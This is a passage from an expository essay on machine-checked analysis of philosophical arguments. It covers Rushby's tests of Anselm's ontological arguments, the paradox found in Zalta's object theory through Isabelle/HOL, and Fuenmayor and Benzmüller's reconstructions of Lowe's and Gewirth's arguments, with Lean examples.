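Rushby classifies Realization as indirectly begging the question, since the proof needs a being with g's properties plus existence and Realization generalizes that need. He concedes that choosing the right set of properties takes some insight, which a defender could cite in Realization's favour. In 2016 he had found that Realization and the definition of "greater" together imply that a God must have *every* greater-making property, which is stronger evidence of how much the premise contains.

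Realization also makes Premise 1 unnecessary. Applying Realization to the set of all greater-making properties yields a being that has them all. No being can have more of them, so this being is God, and it exists if existence is one of them. An auditor who looked for unnecessary premises would find Premise 1, even though it represents Anselm's opening claim that even the fool has such a being in his understanding.

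Realization may also be false, because some greater-making properties may be incompatible. For example, perfect justice means giving everyone exactly the punishment they deserve, while perfect mercy may mean giving less. Richard Campbell, who defends Anselm, rejects the premise as false. Rushby's simplified version of Campbell's approach replaces it with the premise that for any being that does not exist in reality, there is another just like it that does. This is much closer to Anselm's text, but it is also exactly what the proof is missing at its key step, so Rushby's third test flags it too.

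### Vacuity and the perfect island

Rushby considers another defect more serious. He calls an argument *vacuous* if its proof works when the central term has no definition. In Eder and Ramharter's first version, replace Greater 1 with its rearranged form and tell PVS not to unfold the definition of God. The proof still succeeds. In Lean it looks like this:

```
example (Being : Type) (God E : Being → Prop)
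    (premise1 : ∃ x, God x)
    (greater : ∀ x, God x → E x) :
    ∃ x, God x ∧ E x :=
  premise1.elim (fun x hx => ⟨x, hx, greater x hx⟩)
```

The relation "greater than" no longer appears, and `God` is a variable that can stand for anything. If it stands for "most perfect island", the result resembles the parody that the monk Gaunilo wrote against Anselm around 1079 to argue that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

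Rushby derives vacuous variants from all of Eder and Ramharter's versions and from his simplified version of Campbell's. He can't do the same with Oppenheimer and Zalta's version, because it needs the definition of God to prove that there is exactly one. He then argues that the originals have the same defect as their variants, because someone could construct them by starting with "God" and "exists" as undefined words, assuming that there is a God in the understanding, and working backwards to the premise needed to prove that God exists. Only then would they add a definition of "God" and rearrange the premise until its origin is hard to see. Rushby doesn't accuse anyone of working this way, but he thinks that nobody can believe the premise after seeing how easily this method produces it.

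The step from the variants to the originals is open to question. The island argument is valid, but it needs the premise that a most perfect island exists in reality if there is one in the understanding, which Greater 1 doesn't imply. If a most perfect island is one that no other *island* surpasses, and it doesn't exist, Greater 1 implies only that something is greater than it. That could be a mountain or an angel, so there is no contradiction. The parody needs the stronger and less plausible claim that some island is greater.

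In 2013, Rushby gave a different answer to Gaunilo. He wrote that Premise 1 is false of islands because one can always add another palm tree. He also wrote that a critic might then reject Premise 1 for God as well.

Vacuity establishes that the proof does not use the meaning of "greater". Whatever distinguishes God from an island must come from the reasons for believing the premises, and an auditor will not find those reasons in the formalization.

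### Objections to the tests

Eder and Ramharter reject the whole charge of begging the question. The premises of a valid argument must contain its conclusion, they argue, since "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat." Rushby agrees, but replies that they also require the conclusion to be well hidden, because an argument can convince people only if they can accept the premises without already seeing that the conclusion follows. His tests are meant to show how well the conclusion is hidden. If a contrapositive and a definition are enough to expose it, the argument loses much of its power to persuade.

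This makes begging the question a matter of degree, and Rushby had trouble deciding which premises to flag. In a valid argument, every premise implies that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. Flagging every premise with this implication, as he was tempted to do, would therefore flag them all. He suggests flagging a premise only if one can derive the implication from it by unfolding definitions and rearranging "and", "or", "not" and "if", which makes Greater 2 a borderline case.

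In *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*, Oppenheimer and Zalta responded to critics of their work, and Rushby answered them in additions to his paper. They object that he attributes begging the question to premises, when it is a fault of arguments. He answers that philosophers have long directed the charge at particular premises in the context of an argument, as David Lewis did when he worried that one of his own premises about Anselm was circular. The definition of strict begging refers to the whole argument, P and C as well as Q, so this objection seems to be mostly about words.

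Their other objection is better. It starts with an argument from the premises "A if and only if B" and "B if and only if C" to the conclusion "C if and only if A", which they think does not beg the question. Adding A as a premise and changing the conclusion to C produces an argument that they say Rushby would flag, although it is equivalent to the first. Rushby replies that his test is at least consistent, because it flags both. He accepts the criticism if their point is that the test does not discriminate well enough.

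The problem goes further than their example. The argument "if the lamp is on, somebody is home; the lamp is on; so somebody is home" strictly begs the question, because given that the lamp is on, the first premise is true exactly when somebody is home. Yet a visitor might have learned the first premise from a neighbour last week and find the argument informative. Rushby discusses a similar case, in which "p or q" and "not q" yield p. He defends the verdict on the grounds that nobody can believe "p or q" independently of p after granting "not q". But people can have separate evidence for the two premises. Whether an argument begs the question depends on how somebody came to believe the premises, which a formula does not represent.

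The strict test also flags Premise 1 in Eder and Ramharter's versions, since "some God exists in reality" implies "there is a God in the understanding". It flags the premise "something exists" for the same reason. Rushby calls it unreasonable to fault these premises, because they merely get the argument started, and he says his tests identify candidates for a person to judge. His defense of Premise 1 is open to dispute, however, since in 2013 he wrote that it comes very close to assuming what the argument is supposed to prove.

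### The modal argument of *Proslogion* III

The next chapter of the *Proslogion* contains what many philosophers now read as a separate argument. Anselm writes that one can conceive of a being that cannot be conceived not to exist, and that such a being is greater than one that can. Rushby (2020), in *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm’s Modal Ontological Argument*, checked five published formalizations, which treat "conceivable" as "possible". Let g stand for "there is a being than which nothing is greater". The simplest version runs:

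- Anselm's Principle: g → □g. If God exists, God exists necessarily.
- Possibility: ◇g. God possibly exists.
- Therefore g.

Rushby's first attempt to prove this in PVS was incomplete. It established that g is true in some world v accessible from w, but not that w is accessible from v, which the proof also required. The argument therefore depends on symmetry, the condition behind the KB law. Rushby regards symmetry as uncontroversial for this kind of necessity, which he thinks S5 describes correctly.

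Given symmetry, Anselm's Principle implies "if God is possible, God exists" without the second premise. If g is true at some accessible world, then □g is also true there by the principle, so g is possibly necessary. With symmetry, whatever is possibly necessary is true, so g is true.

This leaves "if God is possible, God exists; God is possible; so God exists", which Rushby calls trivial. The other four versions reduce to the same pattern, though they differ in whether the principle itself is necessary, whether the conclusion is g or □g, and which modal axiom they cite. Rushby later conceded that some implication of this form holds in any valid argument, and said he calls this one trivial because the premises and conclusion express it so directly.

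The reduction means that anyone who accepts Anselm's Principle and symmetry, and assumes that whatever is true is possible, has to treat "God is possible" as equivalent to "God exists". A coherent description of God is therefore not enough to support the claim that God is possible. A sceptic can also argue from "possibly, God does not exist" to the conclusion that God does not exist. If g were true at w, Anselm's Principle would make it true at every accessible world, including the one where God does not exist, so g is false at w. This argument does not need symmetry.

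A reviewer told Rushby that his results had been "common knowledge in the field for at least the past forty years". In his defence, Rushby cited a 1997 paper in the same journal, in which Dale Jacquette had called a correct step in Charles Hartshorne's version of the argument false. The step is "from A → B, infer □¬B → □¬A". Jacquette's counterexample takes A as "snow is red" and B as "2 + 2 = 5". In the actual world, A → B is true simply because snow is not red. It is necessary that 2 + 2 is not 5, but it is not necessary that snow is not red, so the inference fails. Hartshorne's premise, however, holds at *every* world, which makes the inference valid. Jacquette's notation does not distinguish a premise that holds in the actual world from one that holds at every world, but in PVS they are different formulas.

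In 2021 Andrzej Biłat proposed premises that reach the same conclusion with fewer modal axioms. One of them, "if God does not exist, God is not possible", needs none. In a 2024 postscript, Rushby points out that this is the contrapositive of "if God is possible, God exists", which had already been derived from symmetry and Anselm's Principle. Biłat's proof has fewer dependencies because it assumes what the earlier proof derived. The new premise is also much less plausible than Anselm's Principle, and a reader who doubts symmetry can no longer see where the argument uses it.

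## Zalta's theory of abstract objects: a contradiction in the background theory

Each version of Anselm's argument has a handful of premises, but philosophers also build whole theories, in which many proofs share the same axioms, definitions and rules for forming terms. An example is the theory of abstract objects, or object theory, which Edward Zalta has developed since the early 1980s. In *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) reported that they had rebuilt the theory in Isabelle/HOL and found a contradiction in its working version.

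### Exemplifying and encoding

Zalta presents the theory in an online monograph, *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*, which he revises regularly. He intends it to cover numbers, possible worlds, Plato's Forms, fictional characters and much else. The theory starts from a distinction that the philosopher Ernst Mally drew in 1912. Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, *exemplifies* the property of being a detective. Sherlock Holmes, who is not a real person, *encodes* that property rather than exemplifies it, which means that it belongs to the character as the stories describe him. Holmes does exemplify other properties, such as being a fictional character.

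Every object exemplifies either a given property or its negation, but an abstract object can encode neither. The stories do not settle whether Holmes has a mole on his left foot, so he encodes neither having one nor lacking one. An abstract object can also encode both roundness and squareness without contradiction, because it does not exemplify them.

In symbols, Fx means "x exemplifies F" and xF means "x encodes F". An object is ordinary if it could be concrete and abstract if it could not, and ordinary objects encode nothing. The central axiom is the comprehension principle, in which A!x means "x is abstract" and ↔ means "if and only if":

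- ∃x (A!x ∧ ∀F (xF ↔ φ)), where φ is any condition on properties that does not mention x.

For any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting it. If the condition is "Socrates exemplifies F", the object encodes exactly Socrates's properties, and Zalta identifies it with the concept of Socrates in Leibniz's sense. Abstract objects are identical if they necessarily encode the same properties, so there is only one such object for each condition.

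Properties are identical if the same objects necessarily encode them. Having a heart and having a kidney can therefore be different properties even if every creature with either one has the other too.

### An old paradox

The theory also needs names for complex properties. The expression [λx φ] names the property of being an x such that φ, and a rule called β-conversion gives its meaning: an object exemplifies [λx φ] if and only if φ is true of that object.

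In 1978 the philosopher Romane Clark described a paradox that arises if φ can be any formula, and George Boolos later reconstructed it independently. Let K be [λx ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx)], the property of encoding a property that one does not exemplify.

1. By comprehension, some abstract object a encodes K and nothing else.
2. Suppose that a exemplifies K. By β-conversion, a encodes some property that it does not exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so a does not exemplify K, which contradicts the supposition.
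3. So a does not exemplify K. By β-conversion, a exemplifies every property that it encodes. But a encodes K, so it exemplifies K, which is a contradiction.

The reasoning resembles Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. In Lean it takes two assumptions:

```
example (Object Property : Type)
    (Has Encodes : Object → Property → Prop)
    (K : Property) (a : Object)
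    (beta : ∀ x, Has x K ↔ ∃ F, Encodes x F ∧ ¬ Has x F)
    (comp : ∀ F, Encodes a F ↔ F = K) :
    False := by
  have notK : ¬ Has a K := by
    intro h
    obtain ⟨P, enc, notP⟩ := (beta a).mp h
    rw [(comp P).mp enc] at notP
    exact notP h
  exact notK ((beta a).mpr ⟨K, (comp K).mpr rfl, notK⟩)
```

The assumption `comp` is the instance of comprehension from step 1, and `beta` is β-conversion for K. Zalta blocked the paradox with a grammatical rule that no λ-expression could contain an encoding formula, so the language had no name for K.

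### Rebuilding the theory in layers

This ban makes object theory hard to run in Isabelle/HOL. Higher-order logic treats "for every x, φ" as a statement about the function that takes x to φ. So every formula that can follow "for every x" also yields a function, and properties are usually represented as functions. Object theory needs general statements about encoding but must not turn all of them into properties. Oppenheimer and Zalta argued in 2011 that a logic built on functions could not properly represent the theory. In a project for his university course, Daniel Kirchner proved that Benzmüller's early attempts were inconsistent. He then built a new version for his master's thesis, *Representation and Partial Automation of the Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Isabelle/HOL* (Kirchner 2017).

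A further difficulty concerns the number of abstract objects. Comprehension supplies one for every set of properties, and by Cantor's theorem any collection has more subsets than members, so there must be more abstract objects than properties. But if R is a relation, there seems to be a different property, "bearing R to y", for each abstract object y, which would mean there are at least as many properties as abstract objects.

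Kirchner adapted a solution by the logician Peter Aczel. The model has a collection of basic items, and a property is a function that is true or false of each item. An abstract object is a set of properties, and the model assigns it one of the basic items as a proxy. The object encodes the properties in its set and exemplifies the properties that are true of its proxy. There are fewer proxies than abstract objects, so some abstract objects share a proxy and exemplify exactly the same properties. Object theory also has a theorem that such pairs exist.

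Aczel's original model identifies any two properties that are true of the same items. To distinguish such properties, Kirchner made properties depend on extra "states" as well as on possible worlds. Only one state determines truth, so two properties can agree in that state at every world and still differ in another state.

A model of this kind makes some statements true that the theory does not imply. Suppose that a and b exemplify the same properties. In Kirchner's model they have the same proxy, so "bearing R to a" and "bearing R to b" are the same property. Object theory does not require this. Kirchner and colleagues call such results artifactual theorems. In *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) explain that earlier work on Gödel's argument needed less protection against artifactual theorems because the modal logic used there has a completeness theorem: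 whatever is true in all its models is derivable from its axioms. Nobody has proved such a theorem for object theory and Aczel's models.

Kirchner therefore divided the implementation into four layers. The lowest contains the model, the second derives general facts about truth in that model, and the third derives the axioms of object theory. The top layer reconstructs the theory's proof system from those axioms and a few basic rules of inference, and its proofs never unfold the definitions in the layers below. A user who works only in the top layer can prove only theorems of object theory, and the proofs correspond almost one to one with those Zalta wrote by hand.

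Zalta's monograph had stated that there are at least six properties, and a later result raised that minimum to 16. Every Aczel model of the theory has at least two worlds and two basic items. This gives at least four combinations at which a property can be true or false, and so at least 2⁴ = 16 properties. Because this was a fact about the models, the researchers did not count it as a theorem until they had also proved it within object theory.

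### How the paradox returned

Kirchner and his colleagues wanted β-conversion to hold for every λ-expression the grammar allowed. Working from the monograph's version of 28 October 2016, they could not prove it for certain expressions containing a definite description (ιy, "the y such that …"). They used Isabelle to show that β-conversion does not generally hold for these expressions in an Aczel model. They then assumed that it did hold, as the monograph required, and derived a contradiction.

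The gap was in the definition of "subformula". An encoding formula inside a description did not count as a subformula of the whole, so the ban did not apply to it. Let G be a property that everything has, such as being such that every proposition implies itself, and consider:

- K\* = [λx G(ιy (y = x ∧ ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx)))]

The formula inside ascribes G to "the thing that is identical to x, where x encodes a property it does not exemplify". The contradiction then takes four steps:

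1. Everything has G, and a simple statement about an empty description is false, as in the 1991 version of Anselm's argument. The formula inside K\* is therefore true exactly when one and only one thing fits the description.
2. Only x is identical to x, so something fits the description exactly when ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx).
3. By β-conversion, x exemplifies K\* if and only if ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx). K\* therefore satisfies the assumption `beta` in the Lean proof.
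4. Comprehension supplies an object that encodes K\* and nothing else, and Clark's reasoning yields the contradiction.

The Isabelle file *Theory TAO_99_Paradox* contains the checked proof and calls this construction the "description backdoor". The proof's last steps are at the actual world, because descriptions in object theory pick out whatever fits them there. The file explicitly assumes β-conversion for the troublesome expressions and derives falsehood from that assumption, so the rest of the implementation is unaffected.

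The file also records how the researchers first found the problem. For any property H, the same trick with descriptions produces a property F that an object exemplifies if and only if it encodes H. Now take two different abstract objects that exemplify the same properties. Since they are different, one encodes some H that the other does not. The one that encodes H therefore exemplifies the corresponding F and the other does not, although they were supposed to exemplify the same properties.

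### Why checking the premises would have missed it

Suppose a philosopher had used the 2016 version to argue from two plausible premises to a conclusion about Plato's Forms. The contradiction doesn't depend on either premise, so the same system could also have proved the opposite conclusion. An auditor could have found both premises believable and consistent with each other, and confirmed that every step followed the rules, without discovering the contradiction. Gödel's axioms were also contradictory, but that contradiction lay within the axioms and definitions of a single argument, where a careful reader might look for it.

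A dependency list would have been little help. It could have listed comprehension and β-conversion, but many proofs in the theory rely on these, and β-conversion looks like a harmless law of logic. The mistake was in a clause of the grammar, which would have no entry of its own because it is not an axiom. Expert knowledge was not enough either, since Zalta knew the paradox and had introduced the ban to prevent it.

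The researchers found the fault by building a model and trying to prove that each background rule holds in it. The rule they could not prove led them to the contradiction. An auditor can ask for the same test of the background theory before looking at any particular argument. For a theory this rich, somebody will probably have to build the model by hand. With just 16 properties there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of properties, each of which is an abstract object, and a model finder is unlikely to find a model that large unaided.

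The contradiction made every statement provable in the 2016 version, but an earlier proof that never used the faulty expressions could still hold after a repair. Kirchner and his colleagues report that a modest revision removed the paradox and kept every important theorem.

### The repair and the present state of the theory

When Kirchner wrote his thesis, several repairs were under consideration. Zalta adopted one that lifts the ban, so any formula may now appear inside a λ-expression, but some of these expressions name no property. The theory already used a free logic, in which some terms refer to nothing, to handle empty descriptions. The repair extends this logic to λ-expressions and limits β-conversion to those that name a property.

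Zalta's *The Power of Predication and Quantification* gives the current rule. An axiom guarantees a property for every "core" λ-expression, one in which the variable bound by λ never appears as the thing that encodes. [λx (¬Px ∧ aQ)] is a core expression although it contains the encoding formula aQ, because a is not the bound variable. Neither K nor K\* is a core expression, since x encodes something in both. Clark's reasoning still works, but it now proves only that K names no property, since there would be a contradiction if it did. Zalta credits this development to Kirchner's work.

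A λ-expression cannot name a property if its formula is true of one object and false of another that necessarily exemplifies all the same properties. Aczel's models suggest a reason for this restriction. In these models, such objects can share a proxy, and whether an object exemplifies a property depends only on its proxy, so no property could distinguish them.

The implementation also gives a proof of consistency. Kirchner built the lowest layer almost entirely from definitions in higher-order logic and derived everything else from it, so a contradiction in the reconstructed theory would also be a contradiction in higher-order logic. The proof applies to the theory with β-conversion suitably restricted, not to the 2016 version. It also gives no reason to believe the comprehension principle, so a reader who denies that Sherlock Holmes exists, even as an abstract object, can still accept the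 proof.

Kirchner rebuilt the implementation for the revised theory in his 2022 dissertation. *Computer-Verified Foundations of Metaphysics* (Kirchner 2024), his summary of the dissertation, describes an environment that accepts only reasoning that follows object theory's own rules. He used it to verify Uri Nodelman and Zalta's derivation of the Dedekind–Peano postulates, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The implementation does not yet extend to a more general version of the theory, which has abstract relations as well as abstract objects. That version may be stronger than standard set theory and therefore than higher-order logic, in which case a provably sound implementation would need a stronger host logic.

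Bartłomiej Uzar's *Two Semantics for Zalta's Object Theory* (2026) addresses consistency without higher-order logic. It constructs Aczel's models directly from sets and proves that every theorem of a small fragment of the theory is true in them. The fragment omits necessity and possibility and keeps a strict ban on encoding inside λ-expressions. It also omits definite descriptions, through which the paradox returned, so the proof does not cover them. Uzar leaves open whether his models can be extended to Kirchner's.

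## Lowe's and Gewirth's arguments: choosing premises while formalizing

After Isabelle/HOL exposed the contradiction in object theory, Zalta decided how to repair it. Someone who formalizes another philosopher's prose usually has to make such decisions without the author, and often has to supply unstated premises. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller developed a method for this work, which they call computational hermeneutics after the theory of interpretation. They tried it on E. J. Lowe's argument for the existence of God and on Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has rights. Both arguments ended up valid, but some of the added premises have consequences that neither philosopher would accept.

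### The method

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, describe formalizing an argument as a loop. The interpreter writes out the premises and conclusion in prose, picks a logic and translates each sentence into it as simply as possible. Provers then search for a proof of the conclusion while Nitpick searches for a countermodel. The interpreter uses the result to change a premise, a definition or the logic, and tries again. Because a test often takes only seconds, an interpreter can try hundreds of variants, which would take weeks or months with pen and paper. The loop ends when further rounds bring no real improvement.

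The method relies on the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson made central to his account of interpretation. The principle is that one should read other people in the way that makes the most sense of what they say. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore start by assuming that the author's conclusion follows, and discard any formalization in which it does not.

In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) require a formalized argument to be valid. Its premises must also be consistent, must not beg the question, and must all be needed for the proof. To judge the translation of a single sentence, they borrow two criteria from Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A translation is *reliable* if it does not make intuitively bad arguments valid, and it is more *ambitious* the more intuitively good arguments it makes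 valid.

They also distinguish an argument's premises from its "meaning postulates", Rudolf Carnap's term for axioms that fix how words are used, but they admit that no firm criterion separates the two. A disputed claim may therefore appear among the postulates, so an auditor should read them as critically as the premises.

### Lowe's argument from numbers to God

Lowe begins with abstract beings that exist necessarily, such as numbers. He argues that they depend on something concrete, such as a mind, and that only a necessary being could explain them. In shortened form, his premises are:

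- P1: "God" means a necessary concrete being.
- P2: There are necessary abstract beings.
- P3: Every abstract being is dependent.
- P4: Every dependent being depends for its existence on an independent one.
- P5: A contingent being cannot explain why a necessary being exists.
- P6: The existence of every dependent being needs an explanation.
- P7: No dependent being explains its own existence.
- P8: Only something on which a dependent being depends can explain its existence.

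Lowe concludes that a necessary concrete being exists. A necessary being exists in every possible world, while a contingent being exists in some but not all. Concrete beings exist in time, and perhaps in space, while abstract beings exist in neither. Lowe holds that every being is either concrete or abstract.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first translated all this into the modal logic K. They let different worlds contain different beings, since otherwise every being would trivially be necessary. They defined "abstract" as "not concrete" and left "depends on" and "explains" undefined. Isabelle's provers confirmed Lowe's intermediate conclusion that every world contains something concrete. But Nitpick found a countermodel to the final conclusion, even in S5.

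Lowe's argument goes wrong where he infers that only concrete beings can explain necessary abstract ones. Suppose there are two worlds, each accessible from itself and the other. The numbers 1 and 2 exist in both worlds, but Ann's mind exists only in the first and Bob's only in the second. In each world, both numbers depend on the mind that exists there and on each other, and each number explains the other. All the premises are true, but no concrete being exists in both worlds.

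P7 forbids a number to explain itself, but it allows two numbers to explain each other. One could close this gap by adding that explanations never run in a circle or go back forever, and that each world is accessible from itself. Whatever explains a necessary being is then necessary too, by P5. If it is abstract, it is dependent by P3 and needs a further explanation by P6. The chain has to end, and it can end only with a necessary concrete being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's six later versions use other repairs:

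| Version | Main changes | What the proof of the conclusion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adds that whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract, that whatever is concrete exists, and the conditions of S5 | P2–P4, both additions, symmetry |
| 3 | Omits the additions about abstract and concrete beings and P6–P8; adds that y explains x exactly when x depends on y | P2–P5, the addition, reflexivity |
| 4 | Omits P5 and explanation; adds that if x depends on y, then necessarily x exists only if y does | P2–P4, the addition |
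| 5 | Treats "necessary" as a simple predicate and removes all modal operators; explains "explains" as in version 3 | P2–P5 |
| 6 | Rereads "necessary abstract being" as "necessarily abstract being", and likewise for "concrete" | P2–P5, new postulates, reflexivity |
| 7 | Changes the postulate for "necessary"; again adds that whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract | P2–P5, the postulates, the addition, symmetry |

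None of these proofs uses P6, P7 or P8, the premises that Lowe introduced to connect explanation with dependence.

### What the repairs imply

Each addition in version 2 answered a countermodel. In one, a necessary being was abstract in one world and concrete in another, which seems wrong for numbers. In another, beings were concrete at worlds where they did not exist. The resulting premises prove the conclusion, but they also prove that any chair is God:

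1. The chair is concrete at this world. Suppose it does not exist at some accessible world v.
2. Whatever is concrete exists, so the chair is not concrete at v. It therefore counts as abstract there.
3. Whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract, and by symmetry this world is accessible from v. So the chair is abstract here, which contradicts step 1.

The chair therefore exists at every accessible world, which makes it a necessary concrete being. The mistake comes from applying "abstract" to everything that is not concrete, including things that do not exist. Lowe claims only that every being is either abstract or concrete, and he expressly allows for contingent concrete beings.

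Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked for unwanted consequences after each change. They used Nitpick to confirm that the premises do not imply that every being exists in every world, or that every truth is necessary. But one contingent *abstract* being is enough to make "every being exists in every world" false, so this check could not reveal that every *concrete* being had become necessary.

Version 3 adds a premise that Lowe denies, that whatever a being depends on explains it. P8 already implies the converse, that a dependent being depends on whatever explains it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller quote Lowe's objection that a being x may be unable to exist without y even though y's existence is not why x exists. They adopted the premise anyway to see what would follow, and later wrote that this version may be the closest to Lowe's original.

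Version 4 uses a definition that Lowe offered, although he said his argument does not rely on it. If a number exists in every world, and can exist only where y exists, then y exists in every world. This proof is short, works in K and shows a critic what to dispute. P4 now requires each number to depend on one particular being that exists in every world where the number does. A critic might grant only that numbers need some mind or other in each world, as in the Ann and Bob case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Computer-assisted Reconstruction and Assessment of E. J. Lowe's Modal Ontological Argument*, also list Lowe's definition of this looser dependence between kinds of things. The looser definition supports the claim that every world contains something concrete, but not that the same concrete thing exists in all of them.

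Version 5 challenges Lowe's description of his argument as modal. In Lean it reads:

```
example (Being : Type) (Necessary Concrete Dependent : Being → Prop)
    (DependsOn : Being → Being → Prop)
    (p2 : ∃ x, Necessary x ∧ ¬ Concrete x)
    (p3 : ∀ x, ¬ Concrete x → Dependent x)
    (p4 : ∀ x, Dependent x → ∃ y, ¬ Dependent y ∧ DependsOn x y)
    (p5 : ¬ ∃ x y, ¬ Necessary y ∧ Necessary x ∧ DependsOn x y) :
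    ∃ x, Necessary x ∧ Concrete x := by
  obtain ⟨a, nec, abs⟩ := p2
  obtain ⟨y, ind, dep⟩ := p4 a (p3 a abs)
  exact ⟨y, Classical.byContradiction (fun h => p5 ⟨a, y, h, nec, dep⟩),
    Classical.byContradiction (fun h => ind (p3 y h))⟩
```

`Necessary` now has no connection to possible worlds, and P5 amounts to the claim that whatever a necessary being depends on is itself necessary.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller prefer version 7, which they think best balances interpretation and criticism. They concede, however, that its new reading of "necessary" may no longer be an interpretation of Lowe's text. In this version, a being is necessary if it is necessarily either abstract or concrete. Since whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract, every abstract being is now necessary, whereas Lowe allows contingent ones.

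Nitpick shows that version 7 is consistent by finding a model with one object and two worlds. No world is accessible from either, so every statement that begins with "necessarily" is true by default. The single object counts both as the necessarily abstract being of P2 and as God, although at one of the worlds it is neither abstract nor concrete. The model establishes consistency, but the auditor learns little from it about the intended reading. All the premises are also true in a more informative model, which has one world, accessible from itself, that contains a number and a mind on which the number depends.

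### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Gewirth argues that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, grant every agent rights to freedom and well-being. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalized the argument partly because András Kornai had proposed the principle in 2014 as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence. The main steps are:

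1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen, so I am an agent.
2. My purpose is good, at least to me.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them, meaning that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same is true of every agent.

Critics have long objected to the move from step 4 to step 5, because needing something does not obviously give anyone a right to it.

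Fuenmayor and Benzmüller expressed "ought" in a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose basic formula O(φ|σ) means that φ ought to be the case given σ. This conditional form suits duties that arise from breaking other duties, such as the duty to apologize for breaking a promise. They expressed "I" in David Kaplan's logic of context-dependent words, in which a context supplies a speaker and a world. They call a statement a priori if it is true in every context. In Kaplan's logic, "I exist" is true in every context, even though no speaker exists necessarily.

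The proof did not go through with Gewirth's stated premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added three assumptions, partly in response to what the automated tools reported:

- Goodness: if φ is possible, then φ ought to be the case given that φ is a priori good for the person.
- Ought implies ought to can: if φ ought to be the case, then φ ought to be possible in the actual circumstances. This amends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".
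- Interference: somebody interferes with φ exactly when φ is not possible in the actual circumstances.

The proof then runs as follows. My freedom and well-being are a priori good for me, so by the goodness axiom they ought to obtain. They therefore ought to be possible, so by the interference axiom nobody ought to interfere with them. By definition, this means I have a claim right to them. Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second.

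The interference axiom is false if "interfering" has its ordinary sense. It implies that when a disease makes somebody's well-being impossible, someone is interfering with that well-being, and even that someone is interfering with 2 + 2 being 5. The proof needs both directions of the axiom because the obligation logic allows one to replace φ in "φ ought to be the case" with an equivalent statement, but not, in general, with a statement that φ merely implies.

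The goodness axiom causes more serious trouble. It looks like a conditional that has no effect unless φ is good. But *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) lists two rules that together forbid an obligation that is incompatible with its own condition. So O(φ|σ) implies that φ and σ are both true at some world. Now take anything possible, for example that I lack freedom and well-being:

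1. By the goodness axiom, this ought to be the case given that it is a priori good for me.
2. So "it is a priori good for me" is true at some world.
3. "A priori" refers to all contexts at once, so a statement of this form has the same truth value at every world.
4. It is therefore a priori good for me to lack freedom and well-being.

By the same reasoning, everything possible is good for everybody. The published proof uses this consequence to obtain a good purpose, instead of using the purpose from step 1 of Gewirth's argument. The premise "I act for a purpose" is therefore unnecessary, and the axioms imply that a stone has the same rights. They also imply that everyone has a claim right to *lack* freedom and well-being. This doesn't lead to a contradiction because the logic allows conflicting obligations, and Nitpick finds a model with one individual, one context and two worlds.

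Restricting the goodness axiom to things that are both possible and a priori good for the person repairs this fault. Under another of Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's axioms, an agent is an agent in every context. In every context, then, she acts for some purpose, that purpose is good for her, and she needs freedom and well-being to achieve it. Freedom and well-being are therefore a priori good for her, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The proof now depends on the first premise, and the axioms no longer prove that the stone has rights. The goodness axiom still takes the disputed step from what is good for me to what ought to be, so the repair will not persuade Gewirth's critics.

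### Adding premises until an argument is valid

Adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore require an added premise to meet their other requirements too. They also consider whether the argument's author would find it plausible and whether it fits what the author wrote elsewhere. In later work they formalize whole debates as networks of arguments that support or attack one another, and keep the readings that preserve these relations. A premise chosen only to make one argument valid is unlikely to help with the others.

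This answers the crude trick well, but the tests catch only the consequences that somebody thinks to test. Version 2 of Lowe's argument is not reliable in Peregrin and Svoboda's sense, because it makes the inference "this chair is concrete, so it exists in every accessible world" valid. The goodness axiom fails in the same way. Both formalizations still passed the tests for validity and consistency. In Gewirth's case, asking a prover to derive the right without the premise "I act for a purpose" would have exposed the problem.

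Charity can also hide a result the auditor needs. An interpreter who assumes the conclusion follows will treat a countermodel as a sign of a bad translation. That is reasonable for someone trying to understand Lowe, but an auditor has to consider that the countermodel may refute the argument as written. *A Computationally Assisted Reconstruction of an Ontological Argument in Spinoza's The Ethics* (2019) first uses an automated system to show that "God necessarily exists" does not follow from the definitions and axioms of Part I of the *Ethics*, and only then adds premises.

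An auditor therefore needs a record of the changes as well as the final proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller publish much of the material for such a record. The archive entry *Lowe Ontological Argument* keeps all seven versions as separate files, so a reader can compare them line by line. For each change, a fuller record would describe in plain words the countermodel that prompted it, cite the passages in the author's writings for and against the new premise, and list the premises that became idle. It would also list inferences that ought to fail, with a countermodel to each. The record for version 3 would then show that the valid argument is no longer Lowe's, because the proof needs "whatever a being depends on explains it", which Lowe rejects, and P6, P7 and P8 have gone.

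## Gödel's argument: an inconsistency and an unwanted consequence

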